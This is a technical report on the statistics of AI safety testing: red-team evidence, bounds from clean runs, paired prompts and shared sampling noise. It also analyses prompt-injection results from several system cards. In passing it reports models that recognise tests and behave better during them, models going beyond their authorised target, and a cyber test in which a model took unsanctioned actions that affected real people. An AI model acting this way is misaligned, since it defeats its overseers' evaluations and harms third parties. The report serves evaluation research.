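If $q_1$ is 90% and $q_0$ is 10%, one failed campaign shifts the odds by a factor of nine toward the model being acceptable. Kaur calculates that matching that evidence would take about 4,400 clean benchmark prompts at a risky rate of 0.1%. But if $q_0$ is 85%, a failed campaign shifts the odds by a factor of only 1.5, and even five independent failures provide less evidence than the single failure in the first case. If the two probabilities are equal, a failed campaign provides no evidence. These numbers are illustrations, not measurements of real red teams, but they show why an attack success rate is weak evidence unless the evaluator knows how much more often the attack works on unsafe models than on safe ones.

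The evaluator can measure $q_1$ by running the campaign against a model known to have the dangerous capability. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build such models but almost never publish how often their red teams succeed against them. Measuring $q_0$ is harder because it requires a model the evaluator already knows to be acceptable.

Both measurements are less informative if the tested model recognizes the test and behaves better as a result. A campaign that works on the reference model might then fail against an equally dangerous target. The safety organization Apollo tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and concluded that low rates of misbehavior were not substantial evidence either way, because the model so often recognized the tests (quoted in Transformer, an AI news site).

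### Testing for absence

*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a 2026 ICML workshop paper by Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, sets out a one-sided test for claims that a model lacks a dangerous capability. The evaluator picks a threshold rate, assumes that the model shows the capability at least that often, and rejects that assumption only if it would make so few successes unlikely. With no successes, this gives the clean-result bound from the previous section. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their tests to published data and found that several widely cited reports of absent capabilities had too little statistical power for the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims.

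Another proposed method is a sequential test, in which the evaluator checks the evidence after every trial and stops once it is strong enough. The test needs up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is absent.

For example, suppose a failure rate of 1% would be unacceptable and 0.2% would be fine. The evaluator starts with a likelihood ratio of 1 and multiplies it by 0.992 after each clean trial and by 5 after each failure. The model passes if the ratio falls to 1/20 and fails the test if it reaches 20. Without any failures, passing takes 373 trials, and each failure adds about 200.

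A test with a fixed number of trials and similar error rates would need 913 trials and allow up to four failures. If the model's true failure rate is 0.2%, the sequential test takes about 585 trials on average, 36% fewer. The saving is limited because any test that passes a model with a 1% failure rate at most 5% of the time must require at least 299 clean trials.

The stopping rule has to be part of the design. Suppose an evaluator plans 299 trials but, after seeing a failure, extends the test to 473 trials and then to 628, checking each time whether the ordinary 95% upper bound on the failure rate is below 1%. A model with a true failure rate of 1% would pass at one of these three checks about 9% of the time instead of 5%.

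Testing for many capabilities creates a similar problem. If a model has 20 dangerous capabilities and the evaluator tests for each independently at the 5% level, the chance of wrongly clearing at least one is as high as 64%. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi give two corrections. The stricter one, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error by the number of capabilities. With 20 capabilities, ruling out a 1% rate for each takes 597 clean trials per capability instead of 299.

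### What company reports reveal

Readers can do these calculations only if a company publishes the number of failures and the number of independent trials. Kaur reviewed nine documents from AI companies, the latest from May 2025, and found exact counts of both failures and trials for only one result. None of the documents gave the correlation between trials.

Even exact counts can be hard to interpret. Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2 reports that the model gave a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal for four of 328 prompts. Kaur treats each prompt as a trial and calculates a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled five responses per prompt, or 1,640 in all, and users' exposure to harm depends on the rate per response. The card doesn't give the number of harmful responses. If one harmful response was enough for a prompt to be counted, between 4 and 20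 responses were harmful, or 0.24% to 1.2% of the sample.

More recent reports give more detailed results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, covers prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in a web page or file to take control of an AI agent. In one test, an agent using a browser faced ten attacks in each of 110 scenarios. With all safeguards on, none of the 1,100 attacks succeeded. If the attacks were independent, this would rule out a success rate above 0.27% at 95% confidence.

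The attacks probably weren't independent. With the safeguards off, 29 attacks succeeded, all in the same ten scenarios. Independent attacks with that success rate would have succeeded in about 26 scenarios. Counted by scenario instead of by attack, the absence of successful attacks with the safeguards on shows only that fewer than 2.7% of similar scenarios would allow a successful attack within ten attempts.

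These results also combine two models. When a filter detects risky content, the system can hand the task to an older model, which happened in 16% of the attempts made with the safeguards off. Those attempts accounted for 21 of the 29 successful attacks. The combined rate is relevant to someone who uses the product, but it is a poor measure of Fable 5.1 itself, against which eight of roughly 920 attempts succeeded.

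In a coding test, none of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered directly led to a successful attack, which would give an upper bound of 0.11% on the attack success rate. But these requests weren't a random sample. The system had sent about 64% of requests to the older model, and those that remained may have been the attacks that looked least dangerous.

A third test gave an attacker 200 attempts at each of 14 computer tasks. Two of the 2,800 attempts succeeded against Fable 5.1 and five against Claude Opus 5. Anthropic correctly says that the difference can't be distinguished from noise. If the models were equally vulnerable and the attempts were independent, seven successes would split 5 to 2 or more unevenly about 45% of the time. If the observed rates were the true ones, detecting the difference with 80% power would take about 17,000 independent attempts per model.

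Which model looks safer also depends on whether we count successful attempts or the tasks where they occurred. Two attempts succeeded against Fable 5.1 and five against Opus 5, but the two came from different tasks while all five came from one. More attempts at the same 14 tasks would do little to settle which model is safer on computer tasks in general.

Another comparison in the same card is less careful. In an external benchmark of prompt injections, attacks succeeded in 4 of the 5,471 runs that Fable 5.1 handled itself (0.07%) and in 1 of the 1,653 runs that an older model handled (0.06%). The card calls the two rates comparable and concludes that handing tasks over to the older model doesn't weaken the system. But with only one failure, the exact 95% interval for the older model extends from 0.002% to 0.34%, so the test can't rule out that its true rate is several times as high as Fable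 5.1's.

OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra, also from September 2026, describes a test of what a model does when its task is difficult or impossible. OpenAI reports that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went beyond its authorized target 48% of the time when it ran without the usual safeguards, compared with 0% for Astra. The announcement doesn't give the number of runs, but a rate that rounds to 48% requires at least 21. If each model had only that many, ten failures against none would still be highly significant (p = 0.0005), so the improvement on this test is almost certainly real. The 0% is much less informative, because Astra's true failure rate could be as high as 13% if there were 21 runs, or 0.3% if there were 1,000.

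OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also describes a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as Sol. If each model ran all the tasks and the tasks were independent, that many would be enough to reliably detect a halving, provided Sol was flagged on at least 0.09% of them. Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI added a warning that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings.

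A small test can be enough to show that a failure is common. In the summer of 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute reported on a test in which Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without the cyber safeguards of the general release. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations in 9 of the 43 runs. The exact 95% interval is wide, at 10% to 36%, but even a rate at its lower end would make the behavior common in this setting. If all 43 runs had been clean, they would have ruled out only rates above 6.7%.

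Anthropic had far larger tests of its own, but its card for Fable 5.1 reports that outside evaluators, not the company's internal evaluations, caught the recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. The 43 runs showed more about this behavior than thousands of trials elsewhere because they put the model in a situation where the failure was likely.

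## Duplicate scoring and paired prompts

A laboratory can often compare two models more precisely, with the same number of trials, by giving both models the same prompts. Duplicate bridge uses the same idea. Several tables play the same deals, and each partnership's score depends on how it did compared with others who held the same cards, so a partnership with bad cards can still win by losing less than the others did.

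### How duplicate poker works

In two-player poker, the players can replay each deal with their seats swapped. *Composing Efficient, Robust Tests for Policy Selection* (2023) gives an example in which Alice holds the ace and king of spades against Bob's two and seven of hearts, and they then swap cards and replay the deal. If Alice wins 300 chips with the strong cards and Bob wins 500 with them, Alice's duplicate score is 300 − 500 = −200.

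Suppose the strong cards are worth $L$ chips and Alice's skill is worth $s$ chips per hand. Her two results are $s + L + e_1$ and $s - L + e_2$, where $e_1$ and $e_2$ are the effects of everything else. Adding the two results cancels $L$, so nobody has to work out how much the cards were worth.

Computer programs suit this format because their memory can be erased between matches. *The 2006 AAAI Computer Poker Competition*, by Littman and Zinkevich, describes matches of 1,000 hands that the programs played twice, with the seats reversed the second time. The organizers reset the programs after every match so that they kept no record of the cards.

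People's memories can't be reset, so matches against humans use pairs of players. In 2007, two professionals played four sessions against copies of Polaris, a program from the University of Alberta. Each professional received the cards that the program held in the other's match. AAAI, the artificial intelligence society that hosted the match, credited duplicate bridge for the format. Polaris won one session, tied one and lost two, according to Ganzfried. The Claudico match used the same format, with the paired professionals in separate rooms, and *Search in Imperfect Information Games* reports that the Libratus match did too.

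The drawback is that duplicate scoring gives the pair a single combined score, which doesn't show how each member played. *Baseline* (Davidson, Archibald and Bowling, 2013) reanalyzed a 1,000-hand match that a human team lost by a statistically significant margin. One member had roughly broken even, while the other had lost about 1.6 big blinds per hand.

The duplicate format becomes unwieldy with more players because a full match needs every possible seating, which means six seatings for three players and 720 for six. One six-player tournament used only six seatings and still needed 432 pre-shuffled decks for 72 hands. When a card was turned over too early at one table, the organizers had to discard that hand at all six tables.

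### What duplicate play leaves in

Duplicate scoring saves fewer hands in practice than one might expect. Davidson and colleagues analyzed 21 pairings of programs from the 2011 no-limit competition, with 180,000 hands each. Duplicate scoring reduced the standard error by between 2% and 33%, with a median of 9%. Because the number of hands needed depends on the square of the standard error, the median pairing needed about 18% fewer hands. For two human teams, the standard error fell by about 25%, which meant 44% fewer hands. In three-player poker, duplicate scoring increased the standard error for five of nine programs.

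Some of the remaining luck comes from the players' own choices. Good poker requires randomized actions, as Burch and colleagues point out, so the same two players can play the same deal differently each time. The two hands also diverge once the players act differently. If Alice folds weak cards but Bob plays on with the same ones, the cards dealt later affect only one of the two results.

In *Seeding for Success*, Goodman, Perez-Liebana and Lucas (2025) worked out how these sources of luck combine when the outcome is a win or a loss. Suppose two equally good players play deal $i$, and the player in the first seat wins with probability $p_i$. If each game uses a new deal and neither seat has an advantage on average, the variance per game is 1/4. If they play each deal twice with the seats exchanged, the variance per game is the average of $p_i(1-p_i)$ across deals. This is close to zero if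 the deal nearly always decides the winner, and it stays at 1/4 if the deal makes no difference.

Goodman and colleagues estimated these probabilities by having programs play 200 deals or setups of each game 1,000 times. In poker, playing each deal twice reduced the variance from 0.249 to 0.113. In ten other games, including Hearts and Stratego, it reduced the variance by at most 18%. The gain in poker is larger than Davidson and colleagues found, perhaps because the programs in Davidson's study differed from each other and the study counted chips, so a few large pots could dominate the score.

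Language models now also play duplicate poker. In *Game Arena*, Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026) had each pair of models play 10,000 deals twice, in episodes of 100 hands. The models could see all earlier hands in an episode, so their play diverged further as each adapted to what its opponent had done. The researchers say the format greatly reduces luck but doesn't eliminate it.

### The same prompts for both models

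As in duplicate bridge, a safety evaluator can give two models the same prompts and compare their results prompt by prompt. This is the closest equivalent to exchanging seats, because the models don't play each other. Miller recommends this kind of paired comparison for language model evaluations in general.

Let $F_1$ be 1 if the first model fails on a prompt and 0 if it doesn't, and define $F_2$ in the same way for the second. The average of $F_1 - F_2$ over $n$ prompts is just the difference between the two observed failure rates, so pairing doesn't change the estimate. It changes the standard error. Expanding the square in the definition of variance gives

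$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{difference}) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(F_1) + \mathrm{Var}(F_2) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(F_1,F_2)}{n}.$$

The covariance is positive if the models tend to fail on the same prompts. With separate prompts for each model, it is zero.

If the two models sample their tokens independently, the covariance comes entirely from the prompts. It equals the covariance between $p_1(x)$ and $p_2(x)$, the two models' probabilities of failing on prompt $x$. Pairing therefore removes only data noise, the luck of which prompts were drawn, and leaves all the prediction noise. (Sharing the random draws for tokens as well might remove some of that.)

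Miller illustrates the gain from pairing with two models whose scores on each question are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and have a correlation of 0.5. Miller says the variance for one question falls by one-third, which would take it from 1/6 to 1/9, but the formula gives a reduction of one-half, to 1/12. Miller's advice that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000 questions relies on the same error, because it comes from a calculation that detecting a three-point difference takes 969 questions. With the correct variance, it takes 727.

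Miller also recommends the following:

- Report a standard error with every score, and report the paired difference, its standard error and the correlation with every comparison.
- Adjust for related questions. On one reading benchmark, this made the standard error three times as large.
- Sample several answers per question, or use the model's probability for the right answer when the answer is a single token.
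- Calculate before the test whether it has enough power.

Miller warns against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, because this changes the behavior being measured. This matters especially for rare failures. In many cases, a model with a 10% chance of failing on a prompt would never fail on it at temperature 0, so the test would be less noisy only because it no longer detected the failure.

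### Only discordant pairs count

When each model has one trial per prompt, each prompt has one of four outcomes: both models fail, neither fails, only the first fails, or only the second fails. McNemar's test uses only the last two, called discordant pairs, because prompts on which the models agree carry no information about a difference between them, as *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) puts it. The number of prompts on which they agree does affect the size of the difference, however. If there are six discordant pairs and the same model fails in all of them, the result is equally significant with 100 prompts or 100,000, but the gap in failure rates is 6 percentage points with 100 prompts and 0.006 with 100,000.

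The exact version of the test treats each discordant pair as a coin toss. In an example from *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026), a new method solves eight tasks that the old one got wrong and fails on one that the old one got right. Nine coin tosses split at least that unevenly 3.9% of the time, so the result is significant at the 5% level. With many discordant pairs, an approximation is enough. If there are $b$ pairs of one kind and $c$ of the other, the statistic

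$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|b-c|-1)^2}{b+c}$$

is significant at the 5% level when it exceeds 3.84.

Models A and B from the earlier example failed 3 and 6 times in 1,000 trials. Suppose they had faced the same prompts and B had failed on all three prompts where A failed. That would leave three discordant pairs, the prompts where only B failed, and the p-value would drop from about 51% to 25%. This is still far from significant, since an exact test needs at least six discordant pairs even if the same model fails in all of them. Small benchmarks can therefore detect only large differences. *SudoBench* (2026), which tests whether agents respect the limits of their authorization, uses McNemar's test on 45 scenarios, so two models have to differ by at least 13 percentage points before the result can be significant.

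### The most that pairing can save

Let $p_1$ be the higher failure rate, $p_2$ the lower one, and $p_{12}$ the probability that both models fail on the same prompt. The difference $F_1 - F_2$ is 1 or −1 for a discordant pair and 0 otherwise, so its average square is the probability of a discordant pair, $p_1 + p_2 - 2p_{12}$. Subtracting the squared mean gives the variance:

$$\mathrm{Var}(F_1 - F_2) = p_1 + p_2 - 2p_{12} - (p_1-p_2)^2.$$

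The last term is tiny when failures are rare. For 80% power in a two-sided test at the 5% level, the number of prompts needed is therefore

$$n \approx \frac{7.85\,(p_1+p_2-2p_{12})}{(p_1-p_2)^2}.$$

Pairing helps most when the safer model fails only on prompts where the other model also fails. Then $p_{12} = p_2$, and the probability of a discordant pair shrinks from $p_1 + p_2$ to $p_1 - p_2$. Writing $r$ for $p_2/p_1$, pairing reduces the number of trials by a factor of

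$$\frac{p_1+p_2}{p_1-p_2} = \frac{1+r}{1-r}.$$

This maximum is 3 when one model fails half as often as the other, and 19 when it fails 90% as often. The table shows the trials needed per model for different amounts of overlap, meaning the share of the safer model's failures that occur on prompts where the other model also fails.

| Overlap | 1% against 0.5% | 1% against 0.9% |
|---|---|---|
| Separate prompts | 4,670 | 148,000 |
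| 0% | 4,700 | 149,000 |
| 25% | 3,920 | 114,000 |
| 50% | 3,130 | 78,500 |
| 75% | 2,350 | 43,200 |
| 100% | 1,560 | 7,840 |

If the two models never fail on the same prompt, pairing takes very slightly more trials than using separate prompts. Most of the gain comes near full overlap, particularly when the models have similar failure rates. At 75% overlap, comparing failure rates of 1% and 0.9% takes about 3.5 times fewer trials than with separate prompts, compared with about 19 times fewer at full overlap.

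The formula's normal approximation holds up well at the ceiling, even though 1,560 prompts produce only about eight discordant pairs there. All the discordant pairs count against the same model, so the exact test detects the difference whenever there are six or more, which happens about 79% of the time.

### What determines the overlap

Two models' failures coincide often only if the same prompts are risky for both and those prompts cause failures reliably. Suppose one prompt in 100 gives the first model a 10% chance of failing and the second a 5% chance, while the rest are harmless. The same prompts are risky for both models, but when the second fails, the first fails on the same prompt only 10% of the time, so pairing reduces the trials needed from about 47,000 to 44,000. If instead the first model always failed on one prompt in 1,000 and the second always failed on half of those, each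 model's overall failure rate would be unchanged, but 15,700 paired trials would be enough.

A laboratory can roughly estimate the overlap before the comparison by running one model several times on the same prompts. If the safer model's chance of failing on each prompt is a fixed fraction of the less safe model's, the overlap is approximately $\rho$, the correlation between repeated runs of the less safe model that also appears in the design effect. Clustering of failures on a few prompts therefore makes two models easier to compare, even though it makes a single model's failure rate harder to estimate.

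Recent data suggest that different models often fail on the same prompts. Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, gave 6,000 prompts to seven open models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. The models produced 1,535 harmful responses on 509 prompts. Of these prompts, 159 drew a harmful response from just one model and 18 from all seven. These counts imply that when one model failed on a prompt, the average chance that any given other model also failed on it was between 46% and 60%. If failures were independent, the chance would be about 4%, or 7% if only the prompts labeled malicious could cause failures. Some of the overlap was within families. On 43 prompts, all three Gemma models failed and no other model did.

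Wang found a similar pattern on ordinary capability benchmarks, where the variance of a paired difference is usually about equal to the variance of one model's score, or half what it would be with separate prompts. For two models that fail rarely and equally often, halving the variance requires an overlap of 50%.

*Manifold of Failure* (2026) reports somewhat more overlap in failures among five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick. It divides possible behaviors into a 25-by-25 grid. For each pair of models, both failed in 48% to 69% of the cells where at least one did. But a cell is broader than a single prompt, so two models can fail in the same cell without failing on the same prompt.

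How much two models' failures overlap probably depends on how closely the models are related. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) tried about 3,200 jailbreak prompts 20 times each on 150 small models. They then correlated the models' compliance rates on each prompt, after correcting for sampling noise. When two models shared the same pretraining run (the initial training on a large body of text) and differed only in the order of their safety-training examples, the correlation was 0.984. It fell to 0.811 for models from separate pretraining runs on the same data, and to 0.779 when the data also differed.

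Pairing should therefore help most when a laboratory compares two versions of one base model, such as before and after a change to its safety training. But Chang and colleagues varied only the order of the examples, and a real change to the training might lower the correlation. They also corrected for sampling noise, so single responses overlap less than these figures suggest. All the failures in these studies are much more common than one in 1,000, so the studies provide little evidence about how often very rare failures coincide.

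### More prompts or more samples per prompt

A laboratory can also run each model several times on every prompt. With $K$ samples per model on each of $n$ prompts, Miller's formula for the variance of the difference becomes

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\omega^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{K}\right),$$

where $\omega^2$ is the variance across prompts of $p_1(x) - p_2(x)$, and $\sigma^2$ is the two models' prediction noise added together. More samples reduce only the second term, so for a fixed number of trials, new prompts are still at least as good as repeats.

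But good prompts may be expensive to write, and pairing makes repeats much more useful. In the earlier case, where one prompt in 100 is risky and the two models fail on risky prompts 10% and 5% of the time, distinguishing the models takes 44,000 prompts with one sample each or 5,100 prompts with ten samples each. Using ten samples requires 16% more trials per model (51,000) but 88% fewer prompts. By contrast, when measuring the first model alone, ten samples per prompt nearly double the number of trials needed, as the design effect showed.

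If a new prompt takes $c$ times the resources of running both models on it once, the most efficient design uses about $\sqrt{c\,\sigma^2/\omega^2}$ samples per prompt. In this example, that is seven samples if $c$ is 1 and 24 if $c$ is 10. When a model either always or never fails on a prompt, $\sigma^2$ is zero and repeats add no information.

How much repeats help depends on what is being measured. Wang finds that in paired comparisons, prediction noise usually exceeds data noise, so repeats help a lot. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two typical models must differ by 11 percentage points for significance without pairing or repeats, by 8 with pairing alone, and by 2 to 4 with both. Messing found that making every call three times on the knowledge benchmark MMLU led to 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as a better use of the same budget. But Messing was estimating scores on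 their own rather than paired differences, so differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance, and had more questions available.

The number of samples can vary by prompt. *Position* (2025) proposes running each question a few times and then dividing the remaining budget in proportion to how much the results varied, a method known as Neyman allocation. This can underestimate failure rates when failures are rare. A prompt with a 10% chance of failure produces no failures in ten pilot runs 35% of the time. Its results then show no variation, so it gets no further samples and counts as perfectly safe. Prompts that did fail in the pilot get many more samples, which pull their estimates down toward 10%. If the evaluator pools all the runs, the estimate for a prompt with a 10% failure rate averages as little as 6.5%. The evaluator can avoid this bias by giving every prompt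 at least one further sample and leaving the pilot runs out of the final estimate.

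## Common random numbers for language models

Giving two models the same prompts removes the luck of the prompts from their comparison, but the luck of the sampled tokens remains. Engineers comparing simulated systems, such as two designs for a queue, reduce this second kind of luck by running both designs on the same random numbers, so that the same customers arrive at the same moments. Glasserman and Yao (1992), in *Some Guidelines and Guarantees for Common Random Numbers*, call this the simplest and probably the most widely used method for making such comparisons efficient.

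The method of common random numbers gives two language models the same prompt and the same random draws for sampling each token. Duplicate poker does part of this by giving both players the same cards, but common random numbers would also give them the same coin flips for deciding when to bluff. Each model's outputs keep their usual distribution, so the estimated difference between the models stays unbiased.

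### Sharing the noise behind a token

At each step, a language model gives every token $i$ in its vocabulary a probability $p_i$. One way to pick a token with these probabilities is the Gumbel-max method:

1. For each token, draw a number $u_i$ evenly between 0 and 1 and turn it into "Gumbel noise", $g_i = -\ln(-\ln u_i)$.
2. Add the noise to the token's log-probability, giving $\ln p_i + g_i$.
3. Choose the token with the largest sum.

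The token with the largest sum also has the smallest value of $-\ln(u_i)/p_i$. That value behaves like a random waiting time, and a token with twice the probability has half the average wait. The chance that token $i$ has the shortest wait is exactly $p_i$.

To share the noise between two models, the evaluator draws one set of $g_i$ for each position in the response and uses it for both. Suppose a model can begin its answer to a harmful request with "Sorry", "I" or "Sure", and only "Sure" leads to a harmful answer. Before a safety fix, the three probabilities are 60%, 30% and 10%. Afterwards they are 70%, 25% and 5%. One draw of the noise might give these sums:

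| Token | Shared noise | Before the fix | After the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorry | 0.20 | −0.51 + 0.20 = −0.31 | −0.36 + 0.20 = **−0.16** |
| I | 0.50 | −1.20 + 0.50 = −0.70 | −1.39 + 0.50 = −0.89 |
| Sure | 2.40 | −2.30 + 2.40 = **0.10** | −3.00 + 2.40 = −0.60 |

The old model outputs "Sure" and the new one outputs "Sorry". Both models would have output "Sure" if the noise for that word had been above 2.84, and neither would have if it had been below 1.99.

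Daliri, Musco and Suresh (2024), in *Coupling without Communication and Drafter-Invariant Speculative Decoding*, give the exact probability that two models with token probabilities $p_i$ and $q_i$ both choose token $j$ under shared noise:

$$\Pr[\text{both choose } j] = \frac{1}{\sum_i \max(p_i/p_j,\; q_i/q_j)}.$$

In the example, this is 60% for "Sorry", 24.2% for "I" and 5% for "Sure", so the models agree 89.2% of the time. With independent noise they would agree 50% of the time, and no method could make them agree more than 90% of the time.

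The new model outputs "Sure" 5% of the time. Because the fix made both of the other tokens more likely relative to "Sure", the new model outputs "Sure" under shared noise only when the old model does too. The variance of the difference in failures drops from 0.1375 to 0.0475, so the comparison needs about a third as many trials. This is roughly the most that pairing can save when one model fails half as often as the other.

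Reusing a random seed doesn't necessarily have the same effect. Some samplers lay the token probabilities end to end, draw a single random number, and choose the token whose interval contains it. If both models used the same number, they would choose the same token 85% of the time in the example. Agreement could be much lower with a large vocabulary, because changing one token's probability shifts the boundaries of every token after it. Glasserman and Yao caution against equating common random numbers with reusing seeds, since what matters is how strongly the two outcomes depend on each other.

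### How much variance the shared noise removes

Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, apply shared noise to whole responses. Write $F_1$ and $F_2$ for the two models' scores on a prompt. For a fixed prompt, their starting point is the identity

$$\mathrm{Var}_{\text{independent}}(F_1-F_2) = \mathrm{Var}_{\text{shared}}(F_1-F_2) + 2\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{shared}}(F_1,F_2).$$

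Since the prompt is fixed, the covariance comes only from the tokens. Across many prompts, the total covariance has two parts:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(F_1,F_2) = \mathrm{Cov}_x\big(p_1(x),p_2(x)\big) + \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Cov}(F_1,F_2 \mid x)\big].$$

Using the same prompts provides the first part, and sharing the noise adds the second. If each model either always or never fails on a given prompt, the second part is zero, so sharing the noise doesn't help.

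Sharing the sampling noise can help a great deal when models fail only some of the time on the same prompt. In the earlier example, one prompt in 100 was risky, and the two models failed on risky prompts with probabilities of 10% and 5%. Using the same prompts for both models reduced the trials needed per model only from 47,000 to 44,000. If one token decided the outcome and the second model failed only when the first did, sharing the noise as well would reduce the number to 15,700.

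Corvelo Benz and colleagues prove that shared noise reduces the number of trials needed to compare two models when only two tokens are possible, as on a true-or-false question. In that case, the chance that both models choose the wrong token is the smaller of their two error rates, whereas independent noise would give the product of the rates, which is lower. For larger vocabularies, they prove a reduction with Gumbel noise when the two models are similar enough. In the extreme case, the models are identical and their responses always match, so a single trial would show no difference.

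Shared noise can also increase the variance. Wright and Ramsay's *On the Effectiveness of Common Random Numbers* describes an inventory simulation in which this happened because the shared noise made the outcomes negatively correlated. Daliri and colleagues' formula rules this out for Gumbel noise when failure means choosing one particular token. It is still possible over a whole transcript, because the same opening word could lead one model to refuse and the other to comply. But the increase is small when failures are rare, since even models that never fail together need only slightly more trials than with separate prompts.

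### Measured savings

On one subject from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, Corvelo Benz and colleagues compared Llama models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. With shared noise, they needed 40% fewer samples to estimate the difference between the models equally well. The reduction reached 75% for close variants of the same model, but there was almost none for very different models. The published version, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2026), covers several benchmarks and adds models from the Mistral and Qwen families.

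These savings apply to correct answers, which are far more common than the failures a safety test is meant to find. A multiple-choice answer can also be as short as one letter, which leaves little room for two responses to diverge. None of the experiments measured safety failures, so a laboratory shouldn't plan a safety test around a 40% or 75% saving.

### When shared noise changes the ranking

In some evaluations, a judge picks the better of two responses instead of scoring each one. A model's win rate is the share of these comparisons that it wins, averaged over its opponents. Corvelo Benz and colleagues found that with three or more models, the ranking by win rate can depend on whether the models share the same noise or use independent noise, even with unlimited data.

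To see how, suppose every response is either good or bad, and equally good responses tie. Model A gives a good response 55% of the time on every prompt, and model C does so 50% of the time on every prompt. Model B always gives a good response on half the prompts and never does on the other half. Their average win rates are:

| Model | Independent noise | Shared noise |
|---|---|---|
| A | 27.5% | 16.3% |
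| B | 23.8% | 23.8% |
| C | 23.8% | 12.5% |

Switching from independent to shared noise moves first place from A to B, because A and C are so similar that shared noise makes them tie 95% of the time. A then beats C in only 5% of comparisons, down from 27.5%. B's results don't change, because its responses don't depend on chance once the prompt is fixed.

A still beats B head to head, winning 27.5% of their comparisons and losing 22.5% under either kind of noise. When responses are either good or bad, a model's win rate minus its loss rate against another model always equals the difference between their rates of good responses. Counting a tie as half a win would therefore put A back in first place. This may not work when the judge distinguishes more than two levels of quality.

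The ranking with independent noise measures how often a user who asked both models separately would prefer each one's response, while the ranking with shared noise measures how often switching models would have improved a response if the luck had stayed the same. The first seems more relevant to choosing a product, because separate services don't share their noise. An evaluator who wants to know which model fails least often needs the failure rates rather than either ranking. Those are 45% for A and 50% for B and C with either kind of noise.

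The effect also appears with real models. When Corvelo Benz and colleagues had a strong language model judge responses to prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, the two methods produced different win rates.

### Long transcripts drift apart

The main difficulty for safety tests is that the models' contexts differ after the first token on which their outputs differ. After that, the same noise for the 60th token may help determine a verb in one transcript and a comma in the other.

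How soon the transcripts diverge depends on the total variation distance $D$ between the models' token probabilities, which is the largest gap between the probabilities they give to any set of tokens. According to Daliri and colleagues, models that share Gumbel noise choose the same token with probability between $(1-D)/(1+D)$ and $1-D$. In their tests with Gemma models of 27 billion and 2 billion parameters, agreement was often near the upper limit. If $D$ is 1% at every step, the models agree on 98% to 99% of tokens, and the transcripts stay identical for about 50 to 100 tokens on average.

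The table applies this to the example with one risky prompt in 100. It assumes 99% agreement per token, a single token that decides whether the model fails, and no remaining correlation once the transcripts split.

| Tokens before the deciding one | Chance that the transcripts still match | Trials needed per model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 15,700 |
| 10 | 90% | 18,400 |
| 50 | 61% | 26,900 |
| 100 | 37% | 33,600 |
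| 500 | 0.7% | 43,800 |

Shared noise is therefore promising when a model decides in its first few words whether to refuse. It does almost nothing for a failure that comes late in a long task, unless the two models are much more similar than in this example. If they agreed on each token 99.99% of the time, their transcripts would still match after 500 tokens in 95% of cases, but after 10,000 tokens in only 37%.

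Rounding and batching effects, which make runs differ even at temperature 0, can also make the transcripts diverge. When Bjarnason and colleagues ran coding agents at temperature 0, the median first difference came at token 56 for one agent and token 32 for another. Two of the runs matched for 93 tokens before one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". Only the second run solved the task. The same effects would presumably disrupt shared noise, so a laboratory also needs software that gives the same probabilities however the server batches its requests.

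### Keeping random streams aligned in agent tests

Agent tests have other sources of randomness, including the simulated user, tool faults and the contents of the environment. If they all draw from one random number generator, an extra tool call by one model shifts every later draw. The number that would have determined whether a web page loads might then determine what the user says.

Epidemiologists have the same problem when they simulate a population with and without a treatment. Klein, Abeysuriya and colleagues (2024) solved it in *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers* by giving each type of decision its own stream of random numbers. Within a stream, each draw depends only on the time step and the person, so an extra birth or death in one simulation doesn't change anyone else's draws.

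Klein and colleagues tested this by simulating a treatment that prevents 60% of deaths from bleeding after childbirth, which they set at 1 per 1,000 births. When the treatment reached 10% of mothers, separate streams needed 38 times fewer simulations than a single generator started from the same seed. When it reached 90%, they needed only 3 times fewer, because the treatment itself made the two simulations differ more.

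The benefit also shrank over time. In a simulation of an HIV prevention program, separate streams needed 24 times fewer runs to estimate the infections averted after 5 years, 2.3 times fewer after 20 years and 1.4 times fewer after 50.

For an agent test, the equivalent is to use separate random number streams for the tested model's tokens, the simulated user's tokens, each tool's faults and the environment's initial state. The evaluator should index each draw by what it is used for, such as "the third call to the email tool", not by how many draws came before it. Then an extra web search by one model doesn't change whether its next email goes through. Wright and Ramsay found that separate streams usually gave the largest reduction in variance.

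Fixing the environment alone can still be worthwhile. Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, compared tax policies with and without a basic income in a simulated economy of 100 households. Each seed governed an entire training run, so the two versions had plenty of time to diverge, but the correlation between their outcomes across 22 seeds still ranged from 0.68 to 0.99. In one comparison, the estimated effect on a 0-to-1 index of wealth inequality was −0.039. The 95% interval ran from −0.052 to −0.027 with shared seeds and from −0.097 to 0.018 with independent ones.

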